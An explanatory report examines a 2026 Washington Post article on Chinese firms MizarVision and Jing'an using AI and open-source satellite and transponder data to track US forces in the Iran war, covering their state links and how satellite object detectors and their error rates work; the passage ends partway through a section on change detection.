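# The Washington Post report on Chinese companies using AI to track US forces in the Iran war

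## What did the Washington Post report, and on what evidence?

On 4 April 2026 the Washington Post reported that private Chinese companies were using artificial intelligence to track American forces in the war with Iran, and marketing the results as a way to "expose" US movements. The companies run AI models on material that anyone can see or buy, chiefly satellite photographs and the radio signals of aircraft and ships. Some of the companies have links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Cate Cadell and Lyric Li wrote the article, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. They left open whether Iran, which was then firing missiles and drones at American bases across the region, had used any of the material.

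### The war and China's place in it

In the weeks before the war, starting in late January 2026, the United States sent fighters, tanker aircraft, missile defences and two aircraft carriers, the USS Abraham Lincoln and the USS Gerald R. Ford, to the Middle East. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* ranks this build-up as the largest in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American and Iranian negotiators were discussing Iran's nuclear programme while the forces gathered. When Iran refused to end all uranium enrichment, the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States calls its campaign Operation Epic Fury. Iran responded with strikes on Israel, on the energy industry of the Gulf states, and on US military facilities in Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Within days those strikes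 had killed at least four American troops, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal.

The Post's article came out just before the first phase of fighting ended. The two sides reached a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, President Trump extended it indefinitely on 21 April, and he signed an interim agreement with Iran on 17 June, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's timeline. Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026) traces the collapse of the peace to 25 June, when an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz. On 7 July, after attacks on three more ships there, the United States struck dozens of targets in Iran, and Trump declared the ceasefire "over" the next day. Iran launched medium-range ballistic missiles at Jordan on 9 July, according to The New York Times' *US-Iran war enters sixth month and a period of greater uncertainty*, and US Central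 Command counted 170 targets struck in the first 48 hours of the new campaign. Washington paused that campaign in late July, though the Council on Foreign Relations lists further American strikes around the strait since then. The second phase is relevant to the question the Post left open. Ynetnews reported in *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026) that US officials later concluded Iran had obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources before missiles killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, though Beijing denies involvement.

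China has publicly presented itself as a neutral peacemaker. On 31 March, four days before the Post's article, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, met his Pakistani counterpart in Beijing, and the two governments called for an immediate end to hostilities, early peace talks, protection of civilians and safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. *Five-Point Initiative of China and Pakistan For Restoring Peace and Stability* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions neither the United States nor Israel. China also has a stake in the outcome because Iran is a longtime partner and an important oil supplier.

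### Satellite images, ADS-B and AIS

Open-source intelligence is made from material that anyone can see or buy, rather than from intercepted messages, human agents or government spy satellites. Journalists, commodity traders, hobbyists and governments all practise it. FlightGlobal recalls that in late 2021 and early 2022, the US government released commercial satellite pictures of Russian troops near Ukraine to convince European leaders that an invasion was coming. Commercial pictures suited this purpose because publishing them revealed nothing about America's own spy satellites.

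Much of the raw material is satellite photographs. Vantor and Planet Labs in the United States, Airbus in Europe and Chang Guang in China all operate satellites and sell the images. How much detail an image shows depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, analysts typically want a resolution of about 0.3 metres to study an air base, but can find ships on open water using images at 3 to 10 metres, which cover a much wider area.

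Aircraft and ships also broadcast their positions. Aircraft use ADS-B, which sends out their position, altitude and speed once per second. The FAA's *Ins and Outs*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, notes that anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal. Ships use AIS, which automatically transmits their identity and position. IMO's *AIS transponders*, from the United Nations shipping agency, states that ships of 300 gross tonnage or more must carry AIS on international voyages. Both systems exist for safety and traffic control. Military crews can switch ADS-B off and often have good reason to.

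Analysts can sometimes locate a ship that is not transmitting its position by combining different kinds of data. On 28 February the Chinese company MizarVision posted an example, which FlightGlobal described a few days later. The company had used flight-tracking software to follow a US Navy P-8A patrol aircraft from Bahrain to a part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier Abraham Lincoln was operating, and had compared the track with satellite imagery. MizarVision said it suspected that the aircraft was guarding the carrier, an inference that did not require a signal from the ship itself.

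This kind of work used to take a large staff. AI mainly reduces the labour, because a trained model can search thousands of photographs for an aircraft carrier or a parked radar plane and return a location and a time.

### What Cadell and Li claimed

Cadell and Li mainly describe a fast-growing market in which Chinese firms combine AI with open-source data and sell the results as information about American forces. Many of these firms have appeared in the past five years, during a government drive to bring private companies and civilian technology into military work. This policy is usually called military-civil fusion, though the Post calls it civil-military integration. The reporters write that Beijing has put hundreds of millions of dollars into private firms whose AI has defence uses, and that in March it announced plans to step up the effort under a new five-year national strategy.

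The Washington Post named two companies, both based in the eastern city of Hangzhou. One of them, MizarVision, was founded in 2021. It catalogues activity at US bases, follows warships, and identifies the number and position of particular aircraft and missile defence systems. Just before the war, images credited to it showed the two carrier groups in transit and aircraft massing at Ovda in Israel, Prince Sultan in Saudi Arabia and al-Udeid in Qatar. The company is not part of the Chinese military, but it holds a certificate that the military requires of its service suppliers.

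In early March the other company, Jing'an Technology, released what it said was a recording of communications between two American B-2A stealth bombers during the opening strikes, and wrote that no stealth is absolute in the eyes of AI. It later deleted the recording. Jing'an also said it had tracked more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft between the end of January and the beginning of February, and logged over 100,000 movements.

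Most of this had already been reported by April. *Find the F-22*, from the Israeli outlet Ynetnews, had covered MizarVision's pictures on 27 February, the day before the war, and FlightGlobal had examined the posts in detail in early March. The Post added a second company, connected both to Chinese industrial policy and asked American officials how worried they were. Cadell and Li give no single event as the reason for publishing in the war's fifth week, but there had been several recent developments. Beijing had announced its new plans in March. The House Select Committee on China had warned in a statement that companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party were turning AI into a surveillance tool against American troops. On 31 March, the day of the Chinese-Pakistani peace initiative, reporters asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether adversaries were sharing intelligence with Tehran.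 The article reads as a review of five weeks of posts and does not centre on a leaked document or secret finding.

### The evidence, by kind

The most dramatic statements in the article come from the companies themselves. MizarVision writes on its website that it "exposed" the refuelling patterns of US carrier groups, that it tracked the American escalation before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance", and that it can follow the transport of US medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific "in real time". Jing'an's figures come from its posts on Chinese social media. This is advertising, and the reporters treat it that way, attaching "claims" or "claimed" to nearly every item. It is good evidence that Chinese firms seek attention by offering to watch the US military, but weak evidence that they can do what they advertise. Neither company answered the Post's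 questions.

The posted images are much stronger evidence because outsiders can examine them. On 27 February, about a day before the first strikes, MizarVision reported seven F-22 fighters parked at Ovda and four more on the runway, and included a picture. Its labels also identified seven E-3 airborne radar aircraft at Prince Sultan. These posts show that the company has access to recent, detailed photographs and can label what is in them. MizarVision has no satellites of its own, so someone else must have taken the photographs. The images also don't show how many hours or days passed before they were posted.

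Cadell and Li cite Chinese state media reports, an analysis of images posted online and two users of MizarVision's platform, which together suggest that the data came from a mixture of Chinese and Western sources. The reporters do not say who analysed the images or how, and they cite the two users only on where the data came from, not on whether the product is accurate or who else buys it. Among the Western suppliers, Vantor said that it sells no imagery to Chinese entities, and Planet Labs said that MizarVision is not a client and that it had checked that the wartime images were not its own. Airbus did not reply.

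The article also cites a person who works in China's private defence industry and knows MizarVision's platform and operations. This person asked for anonymity because their employer does not allow contact with the press. It is unclear whether they are also one of the two users. According to this person, MizarVision applies AI to publicly available Western satellite imagery and has no real-time access to American imaging sources, but differs from Western firms in devoting the data to tracking the US military. This account is the closest the article comes to an inside view, and it is much more modest than the company's website.

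The Post's American sources mostly offer judgement. US officials and former intelligence analysts told the paper they doubted that Chinese firms could break into the communications of stealth aircraft, as Jing'an's recording would require. One official who follows technological threats, also anonymous, was more concerned about intent than present capability. Much of the remaining comment comes from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He thinks such firms will strengthen China in a crisis, and he argues that Beijing can benefit from private firms while disowning them. He also said that, as he understands it, MizarVision buys many images from China's Jilin satellites.

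Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, suspects that Chinese intelligence, embarrassed at having missed the operation against Maduro, is using the companies to show what it can see. His remark in April restated a suspicion he had raised publicly in the last week of February, before the war began, as Pekingnology recorded at the time. The Post's reporting neither confirmed nor refuted it. Pekingnology, however, observed that a start-up might simply want to be noticed during one of the world's biggest military crises, and Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the South China Morning Post that the monitoring was partly advertising.

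### What the article did not establish

Cadell and Li did not establish that Iran had used the companies' products. They write that US officials and intelligence experts disagree about whether the publicly marketed tools are a genuine threat and whether America's adversaries are making credible use of them. No official they quote says that Iran used them. Hegseth came closest on 31 March, when he answered that adversaries were passing on information they should not, and that the United States knew of it and moved things around. But he named no country, and the Post had already reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information, so his answer is not evidence about China.

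FlightGlobal noted in early March that Iran had gone on to strike a number of the sites and assets in MizarVision's posts, but said it was unclear whether Tehran had used the pictures. The order of events does not show that it did. Iran already knew where some of the sites were. It had fired on al-Udeid in June 2025, eight months before MizarVision published its pre-war pictures of the base. If the images helped, it would have been with details that change, such as which aircraft stood where on a given day or how the Patriot air defence batteries were arranged. Showing that they did would take evidence from the Iranian side, or from American intelligence on it, and the Post had neither. Later in April the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, also could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese imagery, and could not verify MizarVision's claims.

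The article thoroughly documents that the companies published labelled images. It reports no sale of images to Iran, and MizarVision does not disclose its customers. The article offers the opinions of two outside analysts on whether the companies acted on orders from Beijing. Fedasiuk makes the general point that a state can hide behind nominally private companies, and Wilder suspects that Chinese intelligence is having the firms show off what it can see. Neither man, as quoted in the article, cites an actual instruction. The military certificate makes a firm eligible to supply the PLA but does not prove that anyone in the PLA told it what to post.

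### How the claims hardened in retelling

Several outlets summarised the article within days and dropped some of its qualifications. The clearest example is the phrase "in real time", which in the original comes from MizarVision's boast about missile transport in the Asia-Pacific. The industry source denies that the firm has real-time access to American imaging. NDTV's *Chinese Firms Use AI To Track US Military Moves In Iran War*, otherwise a fairly faithful summary, widened the boast to US military activity in general. Kyiv Post's *Chinese AI Firms Track US Troop Movements in Iran War* applied it to the whole group of companies, and also dropped the word "some" from the statement that some of them have PLA links. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, presented real-time monitoring of US movements as fact. It also said the private firms were providing "high-precision coordinates" to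 America's adversaries, which Cadell and Li do not report.

Asia Times went further and opened its article by referring to "China's AI-driven intelligence support to Iran" as though the Post had established it. Asia Times later concedes that Jing'an's audio probably came from public aviation channels.

Another error concerns cause and effect. Asia Society's *China 5*, a weekly briefing, said that the US government asked American companies on 5 April to restrict satellite imagery "in response" to the Chinese firms' tracking. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also says the firms prompted the request, and classes the affair as a use of AI "leading to harm". The dates don't fit this account well, because Planet Labs announced its indefinite hold on images of the war zone on 4 April, the day the Post's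 article appeared, according to Shakil (2026), writing for Reuters. Shakil also reported that the government's request had gone to all satellite imagery providers. The hold extended a 14-day delay that Planet Labs had imposed on its Middle East images in March, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). The company said the delay was meant to keep adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies. MizarVision's posts may have added to that worry, but neither retelling offers evidence that they caused the request.

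## Who are the companies, and how close are they to the Chinese military?

MizarVision and Jing'an Technology are young private companies from Hangzhou, which is also home to the online retailer Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek. Jing'an appears closer to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which it lists as a customer. MizarVision holds a certificate that PLA suppliers need and reportedly has a small government shareholder, but it has no publicly known PLA contract. There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered either company to publish its wartime posts.

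### MizarVision

MizarVision is the trade name of Meentropy Technology (Hangzhou) Co. Ltd. The Chinese name, 觅熵科技, means roughly "seeking entropy technology", and English-language sources also write it as Mi Entropy or Mishang. According to Pekingnology, the company says it was founded in March 2021 and has completed two rounds of fundraising. Its software finds and labels objects in satellite images that other organisations have taken. On its website, the company promises to make geospatial intelligence (information about places and what is in them) available to more than "a few organizations".

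Little else about the business is public. The main press reports don't name the founders or give the company's revenue. Defence Security Asia's *Chinese AI Startup Made US F-22 Stealth Jets Visible* says the company has fewer than 200 staff and links its expertise to the technology company Huawei and to Chinese research institutions, but cites no source for either claim. It is therefore unclear whether sales, investors or the government fund the company, and much of the argument about its motives depends on this.

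MizarVision posts about more than the Iran war. *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes the company's pictures of the joint US-British base on Diego Garcia and of a factory under construction for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In mid-February the company also mapped the route of an Australian frigate, HMAS Toowoomba, on the day it entered the Taiwan Strait. These subjects would interest the Chinese military, but they would also attract readers on Weibo, the Chinese social network where the company posts. On 2 February it published images of Iranian drones in the Gulf of Oman and of an Iranian drone carrier, the Shahid Bagheri, though it did not give the ship's location. Those pictures suggest that the company does not choose its subjects only to help Tehran.

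MizarVision has given two different explanations of its work, both brief. In late February a representative surnamed Wang told the South China Morning Post that its analysis was "normal in commercial operations". In a later, more patriotic statement, the company credited the releases to "industry deregulation" and said that "open-source intelligence needs an Eastern narrative", according to Kharon, an American firm that researches sanctions and corporate risk.

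### Jing'an Technology

Much more is known about Jing'an, largely because it advertises its official connections. Shi Qiaomu, whom Chinese media describe as an Alibaba-trained engineer, founded the company in 2021. According to Kharon, he first pitched it to investors as a city security business, with software for remotely controlling patrol drones and robot dogs. In 2022 the company won a security contract for the Asian Games. In May 2025 Shi told a government-hosted forum in Guiyang that Jing'an would provide "China's new generation of defense technology" and that it measured itself against the leading American defence start-ups. Its vice president, Zhang Zhenkun, is a former officer of the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and also worked at Alibaba before joining the company.

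Jing'an's tracking system, Jingqi, uses open sources to follow aircraft, ships, satellites and military installations, and the company said it had followed the American B-2 bombers. Jing'an also sells a command system for unmanned equipment from different manufacturers, and an automated sentry that guards bases and infrastructure with radar and infrared sensors. At a trade fair in August 2025, it showed a weapon that aims lasers at drones. In a video of the demonstration, a company representative said, "At first, we only served the military." This is hard to reconcile with Shi's early pitch about city patrols, and suggests that the company changes its account of its history to suit the audience.

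The company's financing combines private and public money. In its first three years it received 6 million yuan (about $870,000) in government research subsidies and 1.5 million yuan in rent support, according to a company press release. In 2024 it said it had raised more than 200 million yuan, or roughly $29 million. The subsidies and rent support equal less than 4% of that sum. Some of the investment may also be public money, since a state-owned investment vehicle holds a minority stake. Zhejiang province, whose capital is Hangzhou, has named Jing'an a "seed unicorn", a status that gives promising start-ups easier access to investment and policy support. Most of these figures come from the company, and Kharon gives no figure for Jing'an's sales.

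### How military-civil fusion works

Xi Jinping raised military-civil fusion to a national strategy in 2015, according to *從中共「軍民融合」戰略分析中共衛星技術發展*, an article on Chinese satellites by 李 in Taiwan's navy journal. The government uses policy, funding and regulation to connect state companies, private companies and universities so that together they cover everything from research to production and use. Under this strategy, the satellite industry moved from purely military systems towards systems that civilian and military users share.

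A start-up's ties to the state usually begin with money, much of which reaches companies indirectly. Bethany Allen of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the ABC that over the past 15 years the Chinese government had created many channels for public funds to enter investment vehicles that buy shares in companies. A firm can therefore acquire a state shareholder even if no ministry specifically chose it.

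Drew Thompson, a former US defence official now at a research school in Singapore, told Kharon that local governments have also long given companies in their areas operating funds, free land and office space. He attributes this largely to cities competing to produce successful companies, whether or not anyone needs what those companies make. On this view, a subsidy shows that a company knows how to deal with officials but is little evidence of how good its technology is. Thompson called Jing'an "government-savvy".

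Cadell and Li reported that MizarVision has a National Military Standard certification, but they did not specify which standard it met. China's national military standards carry the prefix GJB. A widely used one, GJB 9001, covers quality management and resembles the civilian standard ISO 9001, under which auditors check how a company controls and documents its work. Certification removes a barrier to supplying the PLA, but it does not prove that the company has won a contract, that the PLA uses its software, or that officers can give its staff orders. It is some evidence that MizarVision wants military customers, because a company with no interest in them would have little reason to get certified.

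A company that qualifies may sell to the PLA itself or to a state-owned arms manufacturer that develops equipment for the PLA, such as China North Industries Group (Norinco). Nearly three years before the Iran war, *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reported that the PLA was using new technology to collect and analyse public information for military purposes, with help from private companies, state enterprises, research organisations and universities. The PLA was therefore already a potential customer for a start-up that tracked American ships from public data.

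Cadell and Li give no budget for the expansion of support that Beijing announced in March 2026 under its new five-year strategy, and do not connect it to either company. Across AI as a whole, the government counted more than 6,200 companies with combined output of 1.2 trillion yuan last year, and wants to reach 10 trillion yuan within five years, according to Kharon. The March plan may increase the rewards for firms like these, but it cannot explain how they started, because both date from 2021. MizarVision had been publishing analyses of two American aircraft carriers' movements since at least 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported in the article that To Vima republished.

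### Eligible, part-owned, paid or directed

News reports often describe such companies as "linked" to the Chinese military or government. This can mean that a company is eligible to supply the PLA, that the state owns part of it, that the PLA pays it, or that the state directs what it does. A company can have one of these connections without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

MizarVision's certificate supports the claim that it is eligible to supply the PLA. Kharon does not mention a certificate for Jing'an, but a company that already serves the PLA has presumably met the PLA's requirements.

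There is also thin evidence that both companies are partly state-owned. Zwartz and Calderwood report that MizarVision has 5.5% government ownership "according to business listings", but they do not identify the listings or the shareholder. Cadell and Li do not mention the stake, so the figure rests on the ABC's reporting. The shareholder's identity matters because a central government body might have strategic reasons to invest, while a city investment fund might simply want local companies to grow. Allen called 5.5% small by Chinese standards and noted that a great many companies have some state investment. A shareholder with 5.5% cannot normally outvote the other owners. Small stakes sometimes come with additional rights, such as a seat on the board, but the ABC reports no such arrangement. Kharon reports that Jing'an has a state-owned minority shareholder, but gives neither its name nor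 the size of its stake.

The clearest difference between the companies is in the evidence that the PLA pays them. Jing'an lists the PLA and Norinco among its clients. The company has exaggerated before, but this claim is probably true, because falsely naming the armed forces as a customer would be risky for a Chinese company. The claim doesn't show what the PLA bought, and the PLA could have bought automated sentries for its bases without buying reports on American bombers. There is no equivalent evidence for MizarVision. Yue Gang, a retired Chinese colonel, told the South China Morning Post that MizarVision's abilities "can supplement" China's national intelligence, but he was describing a possible use, not an existing contract.

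No public evidence shows that the state directs either company, though American politicians and officials have come close to suggesting it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 April, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, described a link between MizarVision and the state through a supplier (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The satellite operator Chang Guang reportedly provides MizarVision with images, and had bought data services from a state research institute in 2021. This connection is commercial and indirect. Moolenaar wrote of imagery "exploited by China" but did not claim that Beijing gave MizarVision instructions.

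Other accusations also don't claim that the Chinese government directed the companies. A source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the ABC that MizarVision was providing intelligence "maliciously", a charge against the company, not the Chinese government. In September, US officials linked Chinese satellite images to the strike that killed three American soldiers in Jordan but did not allege direct involvement by Beijing, according to i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026). The EurAsian Times, an Indian defence outlet, calls MizarVision "likely linked to the Chinese government" but gives no evidence.

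### Deniable help or self-promotion?

Ryan Fedasiuk argues that private ownership of such companies suits Beijing. The government helps to create them and benefits from what they invent. It can claim credit for their work or deny responsibility for it, even when a company is acting on the state's instructions or shares its aims. This would let China help a partner while staying officially out of a war. If Fedasiuk is right, the lack of a visible order is only weak evidence that a company is independent, because a government that wanted deniability would avoid giving visible orders.

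China's foreign ministry denied responsibility, telling the ABC that the images came from open-source channels and that releasing them was "a routine market practice". A government uninvolved in the posts would have said much the same, so the denial is not evidence that Beijing was behind them. Fedasiuk explains how Beijing could use private companies as cover, but it would take contracts, payments or messages to show that it was doing so with these two.

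Some commentators go further than Fedasiuk's general point. Asia Times calls the war a "deniable, data-driven proxy conflict". The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, judges that China probably gave Iran the kind of assistance it had given the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that has attacked American naval forces. It bases this partly on the fact that by March Iran was choosing its targets more selectively and concentrating on assets such as radars and refuelling aircraft. That pattern may indicate outside help, but it does not show who in China approved the help, or whether anyone did.

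Fedasiuk was less certain about the Chinese government's role when he spoke to the ABC two days after the Post's article appeared. In *Chinese AI Helping Iran Target US Forces with 'Incredible Precision'*, Zwartz (2026) reported that Fedasiuk called the material perhaps China's greatest support for a proxy force against the United States in the war. But he accepted that there were "legitimate questions" about how far the government supported the company, and that Beijing might not realise how valuable the images were to Iran. He found it hard to believe that Beijing could not control the company, and said the government had an obligation to step in.

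There is much stronger evidence that Beijing tolerated the posts than that it ordered them, though a company can serve the state's interests without orders. China runs one of the world's most extensive censorship systems, yet MizarVision's satellite images stayed on Weibo for months. David Lin, a former State Department official, told Kharon that the Chinese government is usually very sensitive about publicity for anything military. He took Jing'an's boasting as a sign that military-civil fusion was becoming openly accepted.

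Michael Dahm of George Washington University's Elliott School suspects more active support. He told the ABC that companies exist to make money and that giving images away is a bad business model. If the free releases continued, he would suspect that "a dark hand" was paying for them, and he thought it entirely possible that the Chinese government or military was behind them. His suspicion is reasonable, but MizarVision could also be funding the releases from its two rounds of investment, since free samples are a common way to advertise a paid service. Its financial accounts would help settle the matter, particularly if they showed who paid for the images.

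Other observers see companies competing for attention. Graham Webster, a Stanford University researcher, told Kharon that the claims may reveal less about what the companies can do than about "how urgently they want to be seen as relevant". Pekingnology, which is written in mainland China, warned against finding a grand strategy in what may be "just a company hustling". It also accused MizarVision of repackaging other people's satellite images while letting audiences imagine that it had extraordinary powers of its own. Pekingnology said the firm's refusal to name its sources helped the posts spread and invited suspicion of Beijing.

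MizarVision's reaction to American sanctions in May fits this interpretation. It published a job advertisement with a screenshot of the sanctions notice beside the vacancies, according to the EurAsian Times. Many Chinese internet users praised the company's defiance, and some joked that it had turned the notice into "marketing gold". Beijing condemned the sanctions and promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies, as it usually does.

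Thompson's account of the Chinese market explains how a company can promote itself and benefit the state at the same time. Officials hand out money, contracts and honours, so a start-up has good reason to show them that it can watch the American military. Thompson added that Jing'an's public claims could help military-civil fusion by encouraging other start-ups to compete. Beijing would then gain from the publicity even if each company were acting purely for itself. This seems the best explanation of the available evidence, since it accounts for the subsidies, the boasting and the official tolerance without assuming secret orders from Beijing.

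Both companies have also removed posts, for unclear reasons. Jing'an took down its post about the B-2 bombers and later published a version without the interception claim, which it described as an effort "to lower attention". MizarVision gave no explanation for deleting a post that mapped the routes of American refuelling aircraft. If officials asked for the removals, that would suggest the companies had gone further than Beijing wanted. But the companies may have acted on their own because they feared American sanctions. Jing'an may instead have been embarrassed that aviation enthusiasts had posted the same audio a day earlier.

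## How does AI turn public data into a picture of military movements?

AI models find and label aircraft and ships in satellite photographs, and flag what has changed since an earlier photograph. Other software compares the results with the radio signals that aircraft and ships broadcast. Ynetnews reported before the war that MizarVision uses AI models to identify objects and monitor changes at bases. Press reports give no error rates for its software or for Jing'an's. Published research on remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft, is the best guide to how such systems work and how often they fail.

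### Resolution and revisit time

An F-22 fighter is about 19 metres long. In an image with a resolution of 0.3 metres, it covers about 63 pixels from nose to tail, enough to show the shape of its wings. At 3 metres it covers about six pixels, and at 10 metres only about two. An American aircraft carrier is about 330 metres long and still covers about 33 pixels at 10 metres, so coarse images are enough for finding ships. Researchers therefore use finer images for aircraft than for ships. *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used aircraft images with resolutions of 0.3 to 1.1 metres and ship images with resolutions as coarse as 2 metres.

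Revisit time is how long a satellite, or a group of satellites, takes to photograph the same place again. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a small satellite called CogniSAT-6 photographed ports twice, usually two or three days apart. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers nearly 1,800 kilometres in two days, so one such satellite can show which ships are in a harbour but cannot follow a ship across an ocean. The researchers conclude that persistent tracking needs many satellites working together.

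Michael Dahm told a symposium that private groups of "hundreds" of satellites now take very detailed pictures that analysts can download almost immediately, according to FlightGlobal. During the Cold War, American Hexagon spy satellites took days or weeks to fill a roll of film, then dropped it by parachute for an aircraft to catch near Hawaii.

Delivery isn't always so quick. Castro Traba and colleagues write that on many satellites, hours or days can pass before anyone analyses an image. They ran their detector on the satellite and sent down only a list of ships, which cut the delay to minutes. An image's age when someone uses it therefore depends on the time between satellite passes, the download time and the analysis time, and AI mostly shortens the analysis.

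### How a detector learns

To build an object detector, people first draw a box around every aircraft in a large set of images and record its type. A training program then runs the model on those images, compares its boxes and labels with the human ones, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the model can process photographs it wasn't trained on. For each object it detects, it returns a box, a class such as "F-16", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user discards detections that score below a chosen threshold.

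*SPMR* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Beihang University in Beijing, did this with MAR20, a public collection of 3,842 satellite images showing 22,341 military aircraft of 20 types. The researchers trained their model on 1,331 of the images and tested it on the other 2,511. They used four graphics cards of a type sold to gamers in 2018, which a start-up could easily afford.

Their detector first proposes 300 boxes that might contain an object of any kind, then estimates the type of object in each box. The final confidence score combines both results. Li and colleagues separated the two stages because the box that fits an aircraft most closely doesn't always best show the details that identify its type. During training, the second stage learns from every proposed box that sufficiently overlaps a real aircraft, so it gets several examples for each aircraft that a person labelled.

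*Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) lists the 20 aircraft types in MAR20, of which 14 are American designs and six are Russian. The American types include the F-22, the E-3 radar plane, the KC-135 tanker and the C-17 transport. All four appeared in MizarVision's posts, so a company could have trained a detector for them without secret material. But a MizarVision picture reproduced by FlightGlobal also has labels for the KC-46 tanker, the P-8 patrol plane and the E-11 communications plane, which are not in MAR20. The company must have collected more examples or had people add some of the labels by hand.

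### Precision, recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds:

precision = true finds ÷ (true finds + false alarms)

recall = true finds ÷ (true finds + missed objects)

Users can usually reduce missed aircraft by accepting more false detections, or the reverse. If they lower the confidence threshold, the detector misses fewer aircraft but also mistakes more buildings, vehicles and patches of empty ground for aircraft.

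A detector with low error rates can still produce many false alarms. In an invented example, an analyst cuts a large area into 10,000 image tiles, 50 of which contain an aircraft. The detector has 95% recall, so it finds about 47 of those 50 tiles (0.95 × 50 = 47.5). Its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, so it also flags about 50 of the 9,950 empty tiles (0.005 × 9,950 = 49.75). Roughly half of its alarms are wrong because there are 199 empty tiles for every tile with an aircraft.

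Now suppose the analyst runs the same detector on 100 tiles of a known airbase, 50 of which contain aircraft. It again finds about 47 of those 50, but because only 50 tiles are empty, it raises a false alarm in about one scan out of four, so almost every alarm is correct.

| Search | Tiles | Tiles with aircraft | True finds | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide area | 10,000 | 50 | about 47 | about 50 | 49% |
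| Known airbase | 100 | 50 | about 47 | 0.25 on average | 99.5% |

The wide search is still useful because a person can check about 97 flagged tiles far more quickly than 10,000, but acting on the alarms without that check would be a mistake. Much of what MizarVision published before the war showed large, well-known bases, where even an ordinary detector would be right nearly every time. Accurate labels on such pictures are weak evidence that a company could find a unit whose location it didn't already know.

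### Naming the type is harder than finding the aircraft

Researchers usually report a single score called average precision. They rank a model's boxes from most to least confident, measure precision as recall rises, and average the results. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Researchers then average the scores across all types. The result runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 85 doesn't mean the model identified 85% of the aircraft.

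Li and colleagues scored 85.8 on MAR20. Scores for individual types ranged from 67.1 to 90.9, so a model with a good average can still often get a particular type wrong. When they required boxes to fit more tightly, the average fell to 77.5. They also scored 75.4 on a collection with 50 types of ship, and 52.1 on FAIR1M, a larger collection that mixes aircraft, ships, vehicles, roads and sports courts.

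Finding an aircraft of any type is easier. *Aircraft Detection in Satellite Imagery using Deep Learning Object Detectors* (2026) reports a score of 95 for aircraft detection, but it used different images, so that figure is only roughly comparable with the 85.8. Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring the same model's results at different levels of detail. On 30 types of aircraft, the model scored 67.4 for identifying the exact type. The score rose to 78.9 when the researchers ignored confusion between types with the same role, such as two narrow-body airliners, and to 87.0 when they accepted any aircraft label. For 106 classes of ship, the score rose from 82.5 for the exact class to 89.8 for any ship label.

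Aircraft are hard to identify from above because two types can look nearly the same, while a single type looks different when the angle, light or surface changes. The E-3 and the KC-135, for example, descend from the same Boeing prototype, and both have swept wings and four engines. The clearest difference from above is the E-3's radar dome, which is about 9 metres across. The dome spans about 30 pixels in an image with a resolution of 0.3 metres, but only about three at 3 metres.

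In Zhang and colleagues' research, military aircraft were easier to tell apart than airliners. Their software scored an average of 86.0 for 20 military types and 30.9 for 10 civilian ones. Most airliners are a long tube with low wings and two engines, while military aircraft vary more in shape. The military and civilian images also came from separate collections, which may explain some of the difference. Among the military types, the software scored highest on radar planes, at 90.5, and lowest on fighters, at 77.8. An outsider can therefore rely on it more for counting the large support aircraft at a base than for identifying the fighters.

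Rare types are also a problem, because a model needs examples and some ships have few or no sister ships. In the ship collection, more than 70 of the 106 classes have fewer than 40 labelled examples. For the 17 classes with fewer than 10 training examples, scores ranged from 13.6 to 100. With so few test images, one success or failure can change a class's score a lot. Zhang and colleagues partly made up for the shortage by training the model on written facts about each type, such as its length, funnel and missile launchers. These facts and a family tree of ship classes together raised the overall ship score from 79.3 to 82.5.

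### Flagging what has changed

To see a build-up at a base, an analyst needs to compare photographs from different dates. The direct way to automate this is to line up two images and train a model to mark every pixel as changed or unchanged. Tomanič, Baudhuin and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection*, describe why this is difficult. Plants grow, soil gets wet, the sun moves, and buildings seem to lean if the satellite takes the second picture at a slant. A useful model has to ignore all of this and still mark a new hangar. The two images must also line up almost perfectly, or the model will report changes all over the scene.

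*Anomaly detection in satellite imagery through temporal inpainting* (2025) describes a network trained on sequences of images to predict the next one, including the usual effects of the seasons. Places where the real image differs from the prediction are likely to have changed.

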